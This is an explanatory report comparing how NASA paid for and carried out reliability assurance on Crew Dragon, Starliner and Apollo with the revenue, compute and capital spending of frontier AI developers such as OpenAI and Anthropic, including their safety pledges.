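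Qualification tests can force a company to change its design. SpaceX originally planned to land Crew Dragon on its engines and carry light parachutes as a backup. Qualifying the engines for landing would have taken so much effort that SpaceX decided to rely on the parachutes alone, and it then had to strengthen them. NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019) describes an April 2019 drop test meant to show that the capsule could land on three of its four parachutes. All three failed, and the test sled was lost. SpaceX received improved parachutes in August and had tested them 15 times by mid-November. Boeing used "qualification by similarity", which requires fewer tests of the complete parachute system.

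The companies also had to test their launch abort systems, which carry the capsule away from a failing rocket. When Boeing fired its abort engines on the ground in June 2018, faulty valves caused a fuel leak and a fire. Boeing repeated the test successfully in May 2019, but the failure delayed a full abort test from the launch pad by a year, to November 2019. Only two of the three main parachutes opened in that test, though Boeing said two were enough to keep a crew safe.

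Two test flights follow. The first carries no crew and checks that the rocket and capsule work together and that the capsule can dock by itself. Before two test pilots fly the second, a design certification review records the exact hardware, software and production processes that NASA is approving, and the conditions of that approval. NASA makes its final decision after studying the results of the crewed flight.

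Two flights cannot show that the risk of killing the crew is anywhere near as low as NASA's threshold of 1 in 270. Even Crew Dragon's longer record is weak evidence. It had flown 12 crewed missions for NASA by the end of September 2026, according to NASA OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026). If each mission had a 22 per cent chance of killing the crew, crews would still survive all 12 about one time in twenty. To rule out a risk above 1 in 270 with the same confidence, NASA would need about 800 missions without a death. Human rating is therefore closer to adopting a process than to demonstrating reliability, because it depends on analysis, tests of parts and the judgement of reviewers.

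### How long the safety reviews took

NASA aimed to review each hazard report within eight weeks, but Boeing and SpaceX told the auditors that a review could take six months. Programme officials admitted that they were missing the goal and called the reviews a significant risk to the schedule. They did not track how long the reviews took. The eight-week goal was ambitious, since similar NASA reviews had taken as long as nine months.

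By June 2016, 21 months after the contracts began, the companies had submitted 172 reports. NASA had reviewed 134 of them, tentatively approved 105 and sent back 29 for more work. Nearly all the approvals depended on test results that did not exist yet.

The companies kept designing while they waited. In October 2014 Boeing asked for a variance on how much electricity Starliner could draw while docked. NASA wanted measurements from the final design before it would answer, and the request was still open in mid-2016. If NASA refused, Boeing would have spent time testing a design it could not use. NASA faced a similar risk because it had to start producing its own docking hardware for Starliner before the qualification tests. Any fault those tests found would mean altering parts already in production.

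NASA OIG warned that if late reports piled up, they could get less attention than they deserved or "create pressure to approve variances to avoid design changes". Slow reviews can therefore weaken the assurance they are meant to provide. The auditors recommended that NASA monitor its review times, and NASA agreed.

### What NASA paid and what the companies lost

| | Boeing (Starliner) | SpaceX (Crew Dragon) |
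|---|---|---|
| Contract value, 2014 | $4.2 billion | $2.6 billion |
| The same in 2025 prices | $5.7 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Part for development and test flights | $2.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| The same in 2025 prices | $3.0 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Certification date first planned | August 2017 | April 2017 |
| Certification date achieved | None by October 2026 | November 2020 |

The conversions to 2025 prices are somewhat too high because they treat every payment as if it were made in 2014, whereas NASA paid in instalments over many years. The smaller sums below are not adjusted for inflation and would be at most 40% higher in 2025 prices.

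The rest of each contract mainly covered up to six operational flights. NASA had also given Boeing $480 million and SpaceX $460 million for earlier design work.

By 2026 the two contracts had grown from $6.8 billion to more than $8 billion. NASA and the companies had put in several billion dollars more, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, which accompanied a June 2026 audit. SpaceX has flown twice as many missions as its first contract allowed for, and NASA paid for the extra ones, so the growth does not measure overspending on development. There is no official overrun figure because the programme never set a cost or schedule baseline, according to GAO's *NASA* (2026), an annual review by Congress's auditors.

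Some of the growth went to Boeing, which was running late. NASA agreed to pay the company $287.2 million above its fixed prices for four missions, partly to avoid a gap in flights and partly to keep Boeing in the programme. In 2019 NASA OIG judged $187 million of this unnecessary and noted that NASA had not given SpaceX a chance to propose its own solution. The 2026 audit questioned another $127.9 million, which NASA had paid for Boeing missions that might never fly.

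*NASA's IG* (Zimmerman, 2026), a blog post sharply critical of Starliner, says Boeing has lost more than $2 billion on the project. If most of that went on development, the work has cost about twice the price NASA agreed to pay. SpaceX's own contribution is harder to establish because the auditors do not divide the extra billions between NASA and the two companies.

The delays cost NASA money too. In the programme's early years, Congress gave it $1.1 billion less than presidents had requested, which helped move the target for regular flights from 2015 to 2017. Technical problems caused most of the later delay. NASA had to use or reserve 12 more seats on Russia's Soyuz spacecraft after 2017 for about $1 billion, nearly as much as SpaceX's whole development price.

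### Starliner's crewed test

Boeing flew Starliner twice without a crew, although the original plan called for only one such flight. In June 2024 the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew it to the International Space Station. Helium leaked on the way, and several of the small thrusters that steer the capsule failed. The capsule docked safely, but NASA decided not to bring the astronauts home in it. It returned empty that September and had another propulsion failure on the way down (NASASpaceflight, 2026). Wilmore and Williams came back in a Crew Dragon in March 2025, after more than nine months on a mission planned to last little more than a week.

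NASA took 21 months to classify the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. An investigation team published its findings in February 2026. According to GAO, the causes the team named included insufficient thruster testing, gaps in qualification, Boeing's weak supervision of its subcontractors and NASA's incomplete knowledge of the vehicle. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said that Starliner's "qualification deficiencies" made it "less reliable for crew survival than other crewed vehicles". In the same speech, quoted in The Space Review, he accepted much of the responsibility on NASA's behalf because the agency had managed the contract, accepted the vehicle and launched the crew.

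The 2026 audit attributes NASA's decision to accept it partly to Boeing's reputation. Boeing had long experience of spaceflight and was using parts that had flown before, so NASA was overconfident and accepted the company's unrealistic schedules for launches and test flights. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (Howell, 2026) quotes the auditors on the "pressure to adhere to this aggressive schedule" that followed. Signs of this pressure had appeared by 2019, when NASA was letting both companies postpone or change features they were supposed to demonstrate on their uncrewed flights.

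NASA also wanted two suppliers, so that one could cover for the other. That wish at times overrode technical concerns about Starliner, according to the investigators' findings in Aerospace America. Witnesses often told the investigators they believed the programme's managers, who were supposed to judge the launch, "could only succeed if Starliner launched".

The audit also found that Boeing's flight simulator had shown failures during crew training. NASA's contract gave it a limited right to see the simulator data, but NASA did not use that right before the crewed flight and so never fully analysed the failures. The auditors do not say that the data would have revealed the thruster fault, but their finding shows that a right to inspect is of little use unless the inspector has the staff and the will to use it. NASA cut nearly 22 per cent of its civil servants in 2025, and the auditors expect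 the resulting staff shortage to hinder oversight and slow Starliner's certification.

The audit put certification in 2027 at the earliest, but NASA has since moved the next crewed flight to 2028. *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (Xinhua, 2026) describes the plan NASA announced on 28 September 2026. Starliner will first carry cargo, without a crew, to test changes that keep its thrusters cooler. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) gives January 2027 as the launch date. Boeing will then redesign the thruster valves, fit new thrusters and batteries to the crew module and modify the parachutes. Starliner's current rocket, the Atlas V, is about to retire, so NASA will also have to certify its replacement, the Vulcan, to carry crew. NASA plans to retire the space station around 2030, which would leave Starliner two or three years of service.

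### How much of the money bought assurance?

The published figures are not detailed enough to give a useful range for the cost of qualification. NASA bought only a few pieces of assurance separately. In December 2012 it paid three companies, including Boeing and SpaceX, a total of nearly $30 million to write certification plans and work out what evidence they would need. The main contracts also allowed up to $150 million per company for special studies, such as extra parachute tests. By May 2019 NASA had awarded $32 million for such studies to Boeing and $49 million to SpaceX. Assuming that each company's certification plan cost about $10 million, the separate pieces come to $42 million for Boeing, or 2 per cent of its development price, and $59 million for SpaceX, or 5 per cent.

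The true share must be much larger, because the development price covered the hazard reports, qualification tests, abort tests and test flights. But that price also paid for designing the capsules, so assurance cannot account for all of it. For each company, the lower bound on the cost of assurance is therefore tens of millions of dollars, and the upper bound is more than a billion.

NASA's own staff added to the cost. The programme employed about 360 civil servants in 2019. At an illustrative $200,000 a year each, in 2025 prices, they would have cost $72 million a year, or about $440 million between the award of the contracts and Crew Dragon's certification. This figure includes some staff who managed contracts and budgets and did no checking, but it leaves out engineers elsewhere in NASA who reviewed the companies' work.

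Better accounts would help only a little, because much of the work serves both assurance and development. An uncrewed test flight produces evidence, but it needs a real capsule and a real rocket. Boeing has flown the same crew module on two of its test flights and will use it again for the cargo mission. SpaceX would not have paid for stronger parachutes if its earlier ones had not failed a test. An accountant could reasonably count that redesign as either assurance or design, and redesigns after failed tests were among the largest causes of delay for both companies.

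SpaceX's $1.2 billion gives a rough idea of what it costs to turn a cargo vehicle into one fit for people, because Crew Dragon was an updated version of the Dragon that had been carrying supplies to the station. In 2025 prices, the change cost NASA about $1.6 billion, plus the earlier design money and whatever SpaceX spent itself. That sum also covers new equipment that a cargo capsule does not need, such as seats and abort engines.

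### Did the higher price buy better assurance?

Boeing received 1.8 times as much as SpaceX for development and testing, and its price per seat was about 1.6 times as high, but its capsule has still not passed certification. So a buyer cannot judge the quality of assurance by the contract's price.

Boeing and SpaceX had the same requirements and each set its own price, so Boeing's higher price was not a larger assurance budget and does not show that spending on assurance is useless. SpaceX also started with years of cargo flights in a related capsule, while Starliner was a new vehicle on a proven rocket. Even so, SpaceX took 74 months to earn certification instead of the 31 it had planned.

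The two companies differed most clearly in when they found their faults. SpaceX's parachutes failed in a drop test and on a returning cargo capsule, with nobody aboard, and the company fixed them before its first crew flew. Boeing also found some faults on the ground, such as the leaking abort engine, but its thrusters failed with two people on board. Investigators traced those failures partly to tests that Boeing had never done. Boeing and NASA then had to pay for an investigation, a redesign, another uncrewed flight and years of extra staff time. Nobody has published what adequate thruster testing would have cost, but it would probably have been a small part of the $2 billion that Boeing has lost.

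With only two companies, luck could explain some of the gap, but the failures that the auditors and investigators describe would have cost little to avoid compared with the price of the programme. NASA could have read data it was already entitled to see, and Boeing could have supervised its subcontractors more closely. Both steps required time in the schedule and managers willing to delay a launch, and a larger contract guarantees neither. Since the 2026 audit, NASA has agreed to withhold payments for a later Starliner mission until the capsule is certified. That gives Boeing a stronger reason to finish the work, but it also makes each month of delay more expensive for Boeing, which has to report the faults.

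## What did Apollo's reliability work consist of, and what did it cost?

NASA relied mainly on testing to make the Apollo spacecraft reliable. It also strictly controlled design changes and investigated every failure. It tightened its tests and its change control only after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. No reliable figure exists for what this work cost. The whole programme cost $25.8 billion at the time, or about $309 billion in 2025 prices, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*

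### Testing the design

George Low, who managed the spacecraft programme, considered the depth and breadth of testing the most important single reason for the spacecraft's reliability. There were two vehicles. The command and service module carried three astronauts to lunar orbit and back, and the lunar module took two of them down to the surface. Low, in *What Made Apollo a Success?*, lists the tests that used full-scale versions of both:

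| Test | Command and service module | Lunar module |
|---|---|---|
| Heat and cold in a vacuum chamber | 773 hours | 2,652 hours |
| Noise and vibration | 15.5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Surveys of how the structure vibrates | 278 hours | 351 hours |
| Engine firing | 1,475 minutes | 373 minutes |
| Landing impacts and drops | 48 on land, 52 on water | 21 |

NASA also dropped the capsule's parachutes 40 times and flew its escape motor seven times. Some tests led to design changes. After the land impacts, engineers built a new shock-absorbing strut for the astronauts' couches, which allowed NASA to launch in stronger winds.

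NASA also ran a much larger programme of tests on individual parts. *Apollo Experience Report* (Levine and McCarty, 1972) describes three ways NASA considered certifying a design. The first was to demonstrate reliability statistically, which NASA abandoned as impractical and too expensive because it would have taken at least 15 to 20 times as many test articles. The second was to subject a few copies to conditions harsher than flight, which was quick but did not show how parts would wear over time. NASA chose the third, which normally needed two copies of each part. Engineers tested one beyond the stresses they expected and ran the other through the equivalent of five rounds of factory testing, a pre-launch checkout and two complete missions.

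The spacecraft had to pass more than 1,200 of these certification tests. There were too few copies to calculate a failure rate, so NASA's managers refused to treat any failure as random, and engineers had to find a cause for each one. When a fan for the astronauts' suits stopped after a shock test, they suspected a bearing. They found that the bearing was contaminated, but they also found unsuitable grease, an unbalanced rotor, incorrect clearances and a housing that was too weak.

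NASA's *Apollo Reliability and Quality Assurance Program Quarterly Status Report* (1965) gives numerical goals of a 90 per cent chance that a lunar landing mission would succeed and a 99.9 per cent chance that the crew would survive. The reliability targets then set for the individual rocket stages and spacecraft implied only a 73 per cent chance of mission success and a 96 per cent chance of crew survival, or one lost crew in 25 missions. As with Crew Dragon, flights alone could not confirm that the goals had been met. Showing 99.9 per cent crew survival would have taken about 3,000 missions without a death, and NASA flew 11 crewed Apollo missions. Even with Apollo's budget, NASA chose to rely on process rather than demonstrate reliability.

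### The fire and the second round of tests

On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown on the launch pad when fire broke out in their sealed cabin, which was full of pure oxygen. They died before anyone could open the hatch. NASA later named their mission Apollo 1.

NASA had known of the danger for years. American Spacecraft's *Command Modules and Program Changes* describes a specification, drafted in 1963, that required every part of the spacecraft to minimise the fire hazards of pure oxygen. The finished cabin did not meet NASA's requirement, so the fire was at least partly a failure of verification.

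There had also been a general warning about North American Aviation, the company that built the command and service module. Thirteen months before the fire, Samuel Phillips, the Apollo programme director, investigated why the company was late and over budget. In the *Phillips Report* (1965), he told its president that quality was below NASA's standard and that NASA's inspectors were catching many defects the company's own inspectors had missed. Its engineers were not following the agreed procedures for controlling changes, and delays had compromised the ground tests. Phillips thought fewer people could do the work better. The review covered management and workmanship, not fire safety. NASA's administrator, James Webb, apparently did not learn of it until after the fire.

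The fire led NASA to re-examine its *acceptance tests*, which look for manufacturing mistakes in each item that will fly. Simpkinson's *Testing to Ensure Mission Success* reports that NASA sent 79 questions to the makers of 33 assemblies and learned that many of their tests under flight-like conditions were inadequate or did not exist. Of 65 items in the command and service module's environmental control system, 64 had no vibration test. Testers did vibrate many lunar module parts, but too gently to expose bad workmanship, and they often checked the parts only before and after the shaking.

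Under the new rules, testers shook each component for at least a minute in each of three directions while monitoring its electrical paths. Where vibration could not expose a fault, they heated and cooled the component through a range of at least 100°F (56°C). The results up to December 1969 were:

| | Vibration | Heat and cold |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 11,447 | 3,685 |
| Types of component | 166 | 127 |
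| Failure rate | 5% | 10.3% |
| Approximate failures | 570 | 380 |

Low stressed that these components were otherwise ready to install. He thought that if they had failed in flight instead, the first landing would probably not yet have happened. More than half of the failures were electrical, and about one in nine came from contamination.

Testers' mistakes, rather than hardware faults, caused some of the roughly 950 failures, especially at the start, when more than a quarter of the tests on some components failed. Design faults and testing errors each fell to about 1.5 per cent over time, but workmanship errors stayed near 5 per cent. Because the factories were still making mistakes after years of practice, NASA had to keep testing even after the design was sound.

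Simpkinson estimates from the failure rates that the new tests removed about 65 potentially serious failures per flight. On the first six crewed missions, each vehicle still had about eight hardware failures, but none endangered the crew or the mission. In April 1970, an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, endangering the crew and forcing them to abandon their Moon landing.

No reliable figure exists for the cost of the post-fire redesign, which included a new hatch. That cost is part of the $3.8 billion ($47 billion in 2025 prices) that NASA spent on the command and service module. The delay probably cost more than the new parts. The first crew flew in October 1968, about 20 months after the fire. Even at half its peak rate of spending, Apollo would have cost about $35 billion in 2025 prices over that time. The fire accounts for only part of that sum, though, because the lunar module and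 the Saturn V rocket were not ready in early 1967 either.

### Controlling changes

Low applied configuration control strictly and treated every change as undesirable, because even a simple one might have unforeseen effects. Some changes were still necessary because a test had failed or planners had worked out a mission in more detail. Panels dealt with minor hardware changes early in development, and with crew procedures and computer programs. A Configuration Control Board decided on larger changes and on every hardware change after a spacecraft left the factory.

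Between June 1967 and July 1969 the board met 90 times, or about every eight days. It considered 1,697 changes, approved 1,341 and rejected 356, or 21 per cent. That rate understates how strict the rule was, because engineers had already screened the proposals and brought forward only those they considered essential for safety. The board examined a piece of plastic for an astronaut's ballpoint pen in as much technical detail as the new hatch.

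Much of the effort this system required came from senior people. The board's members included the heads of the main technical divisions at NASA's spacecraft centre in Houston and the contractors' programme managers. Flight crews, doctors and scientists also contributed, so the board became the place where the builders and users of the spacecraft settled their differences. Low later said he would have changed few if any of the board's decisions, but he was judging his own work, since he had chaired the board and made those decisions. NASA also held formal reviews at fixed points between manufacture and launch. According to Brendle and York in *Apollo Experience Report*, these reviews exposed problems early enough to avoid major disruption.

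The design made changes easier to control. Only about 100 wires connected the spacecraft to its rocket, so one person could understand the whole connection and work out what a change on either side would do. Low guessed that with ten times as many wires, the job would have taken a hundred or even a thousand times as many people.

### Explaining every failure

By mid-1972 engineers had recorded more than 50,000 problems with the spacecraft and its ground equipment. Adams (1974), in *Apollo Experience Report*, attributes more than 35 per cent of the spacecraft's problems to manufacturing and procedures, about 20 per cent to human error and more than 18 per cent to design. In separate records for the Saturn rockets, NASA counted 422 significant problems, meaning ones that could have killed someone, ruined a mission or stopped a launch.

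Early in the programme, NASA made it a rule that no flight could leave with an unresolved or unexplained problem. The contractor's engineers had to find the cause of each problem and propose a correction. Reviewers at the contractor and at NASA then checked their work separately. NASA could fly with an uncorrected fault if engineers understood it and could show that the mission would be safe even if the fault happened again.

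For several years the system did not work well enough to enforce the rule. New problems peaked at 1,800 a month in late 1966, shortly before the fire. Contractors lost some reports because they had no central place to collect them. They also did not have to tell NASA about defects such as dented tanks, which did not count as failures. NASA widened the definition and set up central offices to follow each problem. The contractors' computer records were always out of date, so people tracked open problems with handwritten logs and daily telephone calls. Adams later suggested that future programmes investigate failures in less critical equipment only when they formed a pattern, because analysing every failure took so much work.

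The first five crewed missions produced 116 anomalies. The pressure was greatest between flights, when NASA usually had about six weeks to deal with one flight's anomalies before the next launch. It had even less time for repairs, because technicians loaded dangerous propellants a month before launch and could change little afterwards.

Apollo 10 returned in May 1969 with 38 anomalies. One was in a fuel cell, which generates electricity. A temperature that normally stayed between 155 and 165°F (68 and 74°C) had begun to swing and set off an alarm. The swings had done no harm, but until engineers knew the cause, they could not be sure that the swings would always stay small. NASA and two contractors analysed the system and tested a complete fuel cell. They found that small disturbances could start the swings when the electrical load was high and the temperature low, but that the swings could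 not grow. They then wrote procedures for stopping them. Low thought the same question could have taken a year or more as a research project. The engineers could work faster partly because, as NASA noted, the specialists investigating a system had generally followed it since its first design.

### How Apollo came to fly every two months

Five Apollo crews flew between October 1968 and July 1969, with Apollo 9, 10 and 11 launching two months apart. Before that, the program had worked for more than seven years without flying an astronaut in an Apollo spacecraft. By the time these flights began, the certification tests were largely complete and new problems had become much rarer.

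NASA also flew the Saturn V without a crew first. The first flight, Apollo 4, went almost perfectly, but NASA repeated it anyway. On the repeat flight, Apollo 6, the engines and the structure joining the rocket to the spacecraft had major failures, caused by defects that had not shown up the first time. NASA ran more ground tests and changed the hardware before it put a crew on the rocket.

Each later flight added as much as the equipment and people could handle. Apollo 7 tested the command and service module in Earth orbit. The lunar module was late, so Apollo 8 went around the moon without one. Apollo 9 tested both vehicles near Earth, and Apollo 10 rehearsed everything except the final descent, the landing and the work on the surface. Crews kept the procedures that had worked on the previous flight and could not change them out of personal preference. The missions followed one another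 quickly because so little changed between them.

### What the programme cost

The $25.8 billion total includes $20.6 billion for spacecraft, rockets and operations, and $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overheads. Some accounts give about $20 billion because they leave out the $5.2 billion. The total rises to $28 billion if it also includes the robotic missions to the moon and the Gemini flights, on which astronauts practised for Apollo.

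The cost in 2025 prices depends on the price index used. *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (Dreier 2019) adjusted each year's spending with NASA's index for aerospace projects, which gives $309 billion. Adjusting for consumer prices, which have risen more slowly, would give roughly $250 billion.

Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, puts the peak at about $42 billion a year in 2025 prices, ten times the level of a few years earlier. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* reports that NASA as a whole received 5.3 per cent of the federal budget in 1965. Apollo and its related projects received nearly three-fifths of NASA's money over the life of the programme, so their share of federal spending in 1965 was roughly 3 per cent.

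### How much went on reliability?

In mid-1965, four years into the programme, NASA's reliability office was still preparing to report what resources went to reliability and quality. The accounts for the whole programme were also poor. Dreier found notes from an undated meeting of NASA cost estimators whose figures for Apollo typically differed by 15 to 20 per cent. Differences that large could exceed the entire cost of a reliability department.

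The best partial figure is for staff. Levine's *Apollo Spacecraft Reliability Program Control* gives a count of about 500 reliability specialists working on the spacecraft at NASA and its main contractors. At each contractor they made up 3 to 5 per cent of the engineers. The Shuttle programme later spent a similar share of its software budget, 3 per cent, on outside checking. At an illustrative $200,000 a year each in 2025 prices, the 500 specialists would have cost $100 million a year.

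NASA also hired General Electric to help with reliability, quality and the equipment for checking spacecraft before launch. Almost 1,000 people eventually worked on that contract, and they would have cost another $200 million a year. More than half of them designed and assembled the checkout equipment. Some NASA staff in Houston resented the company's engineers and saw them as spies for headquarters.

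Together, the two groups cost $300 million a year, or 0.7 per cent of Apollo's peak annual spending. The true cost of assurance must have been many times higher, because the specialists' budget covered only their own department, whose job was to make sure that everyone else did reliability work. Other departments employed the engineers who ran the 1,200 certification tests and the 15,000 acceptance tests, and most of those who investigated the 50,000 problems. The hardware that the tests used up also belonged to other departments.

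NASA's spending on facilities is little help in setting an upper bound on the cost of reliability work. The agency spent more than $2.2 billion expanding its sites during the 1960s, or over $20 billion in 2025 prices. That paid for a rocket test centre in Mississippi, but also for launch pads, offices and the building where workers assembled the Saturn V.

Levine reports that reliability departments generally had enough staff but were short of people with particular skills, such as knowledge of parts and materials. The departments had to compete for those people with the contractors' own design and production teams.

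### What made the spending possible

Apollo was publicly funded and did not need to earn revenue. When President Kennedy proposed the landing in 1961, he told Congress that it would "carry very heavy costs", and Congress accepted them. Webb protected the programme from cuts by asking for more than it needed. NASA first estimated about $20 billion for the decade, but in 1963 he presented a projection of more than $35 billion for the agency through 1970. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* records that the government reduced NASA's request for 1967 from $5.58 billion to $4.97 billion. The reduction took almost nothing from Apollo but a good deal from a planned successor programme.

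NASA was also the only customer. It wrote the requirements, operated the spacecraft and placed its own staff in the contractors' factories. No contractor could sell an untested spacecraft to anyone else. When NASA decided in 1967 that the acceptance tests were too weak, it could impose new ones on all its suppliers and pay for them.

Apollo's goal of landing people on the moon and bringing them home did not change for eight years, so engineers could decide which conditions to test for, and the board could reject improvements that the landing did not need. NASA's engineers had also practised on smaller programmes. In *Managing the Moon Program* (1999), a NASA discussion among former Apollo managers, Christopher Kraft recalled how much they had learned about building and operating spacecraft from Mercury, which put the first Americans into space.

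Apollo had a rival in the Soviet Union and a deadline at the end of the decade. The schedule pressure may have contributed to the weak testing before the Apollo 1 fire. But the rivalry persuaded Congress to fund the programme, and NASA lost no income during the 20 months it took to rebuild the spacecraft and repeat its tests. Support weakened once Americans believed they had won the race, and NASA requested no further money for Apollo in its 1973 budget proposal because the programme had met its objectives.

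## What do frontier AI developers spend, and how often do they release models?

OpenAI and Anthropic each spend more in nine days than the $1.6 billion NASA paid SpaceX to develop and test Crew Dragon. Most of their spending goes on computing power, or *compute*. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic roughly broke even, while OpenAI's costs were more than twice its revenue. Both companies release a major model about every two months, and Google releases one about every five months.

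Headlines about AI spending often mix up four sums of very different sizes. Capital spending buys things that last for years, mainly data centres and the chips inside them. Research and development spending covers experiments, training and staff. The cost of one training run, which produces a single model, is a small part of that spending. The fourth sum is the cash left after a company has paid its costs, which it could spend on assurance without cutting anything else.

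### What OpenAI and Anthropic have left over

OpenAI has not published full accounts, so its figures come from investor documents and from people who spoke to journalists. Anthropic had to publish its accounts in October 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, call its filing the first largely audited look at the finances of a leading AI company, though the third-quarter figures are unaudited. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, compares the two companies:

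| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | almost 50% | 47% |
| Costs | $20.9 billion, before share-based pay | $17.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | loss of $10.9 billion | profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

"Adjusted" means that some costs are left out, which in OpenAI's case includes pay in shares. That pay came to $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it brings the loss to about $13.5 billion, but paying staff in shares uses no cash, so this loss doesn't show how much money left the company.

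The revenue figures are not fully comparable either, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Strauss and O'Reilly estimate that more than 40 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Without the adjustments, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that it had rented $5 billion of compute at short notice, which costs much more than compute ordered years ahead, and had booked a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Competition also reduced its income. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports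 that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the two quarters. This $600 million is more than twice what NASA spent on the Space Shuttle's flight software in a year.

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was much larger, at $80.7 billion, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that it was mostly on paper. The company had borrowed money through notes that convert into its shares. As the shares rose in value, accounting rules required it to record a loss of $72.4 billion on those notes and similar instruments, although it paid out no cash. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash over the same six months.

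At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about 30 times what NASA paid to develop both Crew Dragon and Starliner. Most of it came from investors, who had put in $141.1 billion by the end of June and expect Anthropic to spend it on growth.

### Research and the cost of one model

The research group Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three AI companies, MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic, by purpose. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, published detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. The figures for Anthropic are less certain because they come from press reports of its projections, although its filing later gave a similar revenue figure for 2025, $4.6 billion.

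| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total costs | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff and everything else | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |

Research compute was the largest item at all three companies, making up 42 to 59 per cent of costs. A fixed assurance bill would take a much larger share of spending at some developers than at others. Harpia's Level A flight-control program cost at most $41 million at the hourly rates used earlier. That is 0.4 per cent of Anthropic's costs for 2025, but 13 per cent of what MiniMax spent in nine months.

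Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. These costs have been rising about fourfold a year at Anthropic and about threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

These sums cover both research and customers' use of the models. Research took about 60 per cent of Anthropic's compute in 2025, but the share has probably fallen, because revenue has grown much faster than compute. Parekh calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The expensive short-term rentals raised the figure to about 58 cents in the third quarter.

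A single training run costs far less than a year of research. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the hardware and energy for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost about $40 million. It found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. Anthropic's research compute for 2025 fits that projection. The company released at least three major models that year, so they cost at most $1.4 billion each on average. The true figure must be lower, because that limit leaves out failed runs and the many experiments developers run before they commit to a large run.

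The size of an assurance budget set as a percentage depends on whether it is a share of one training run or of a year's research compute. One per cent of a $500 million training run is $5 million, less than NASA paid each year for outside checking of the Shuttle's software. One per cent of Anthropic's research compute in 2025 is $41 million, about the cost of Harpia's whole program.

### Who pays for the data centres

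Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, as Fortune reported in October 2026. These plans total up to $740 billion, more than twice the cost of the entire Apollo programme. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, nearly as much as Apollo cost in its most expensive year.

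Only part of this capacity goes to developing frontier models. Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably serves other purposes. The owners rent some of the capacity to outside customers and use some for their own products. OpenAI and Anthropic obtain much of their compute from companies like these, so their payments help fund those companies' data centers. Anthropic, for example, has committed to pay Google's cloud business about $121 billion. Adding that sum to Alphabet's capital spending would count some of the same chips twice.

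Google's spending on frontier AI is hard to determine because Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is part of Alphabet, whose capital plan covers the whole group. Epoch AI estimated that DeepMind had the equivalent of between 1 million and 2.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025. Its estimate for OpenAI, which disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, was about 1.7 million. DeepMind's research budget is therefore probably similar to OpenAI's, but the estimate is too uncertain to give a figure in dollars.

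Even the owners of the data centres are running short of spare cash. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations starting in the third quarter. The Next Web reported that by October Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than they took in.

### What developers spend on safety and testing

None of the figures above separates safety spending from other spending. In Epoch AI's breakdown, an engineer who tests a model for dangerous behaviour counts as staff, and the chips that run the tests count as compute.

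In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024, Fortune reported that the company had never kept the promise and had repeatedly turned down the research team's requests for compute. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. A pledge to spend a percentage gives little assurance unless someone outside the company can check the total and how the compute was used.

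Anthropic has a legal reason to spend on safety that an ordinary company lacks. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, because it is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This allows the company to accept lower profits for safety, but it sets no minimum budget. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic is playing down in the filing both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety. Companies write prospectuses to attract investors, though, so the filing may be a poor guide to what Anthropic would do.

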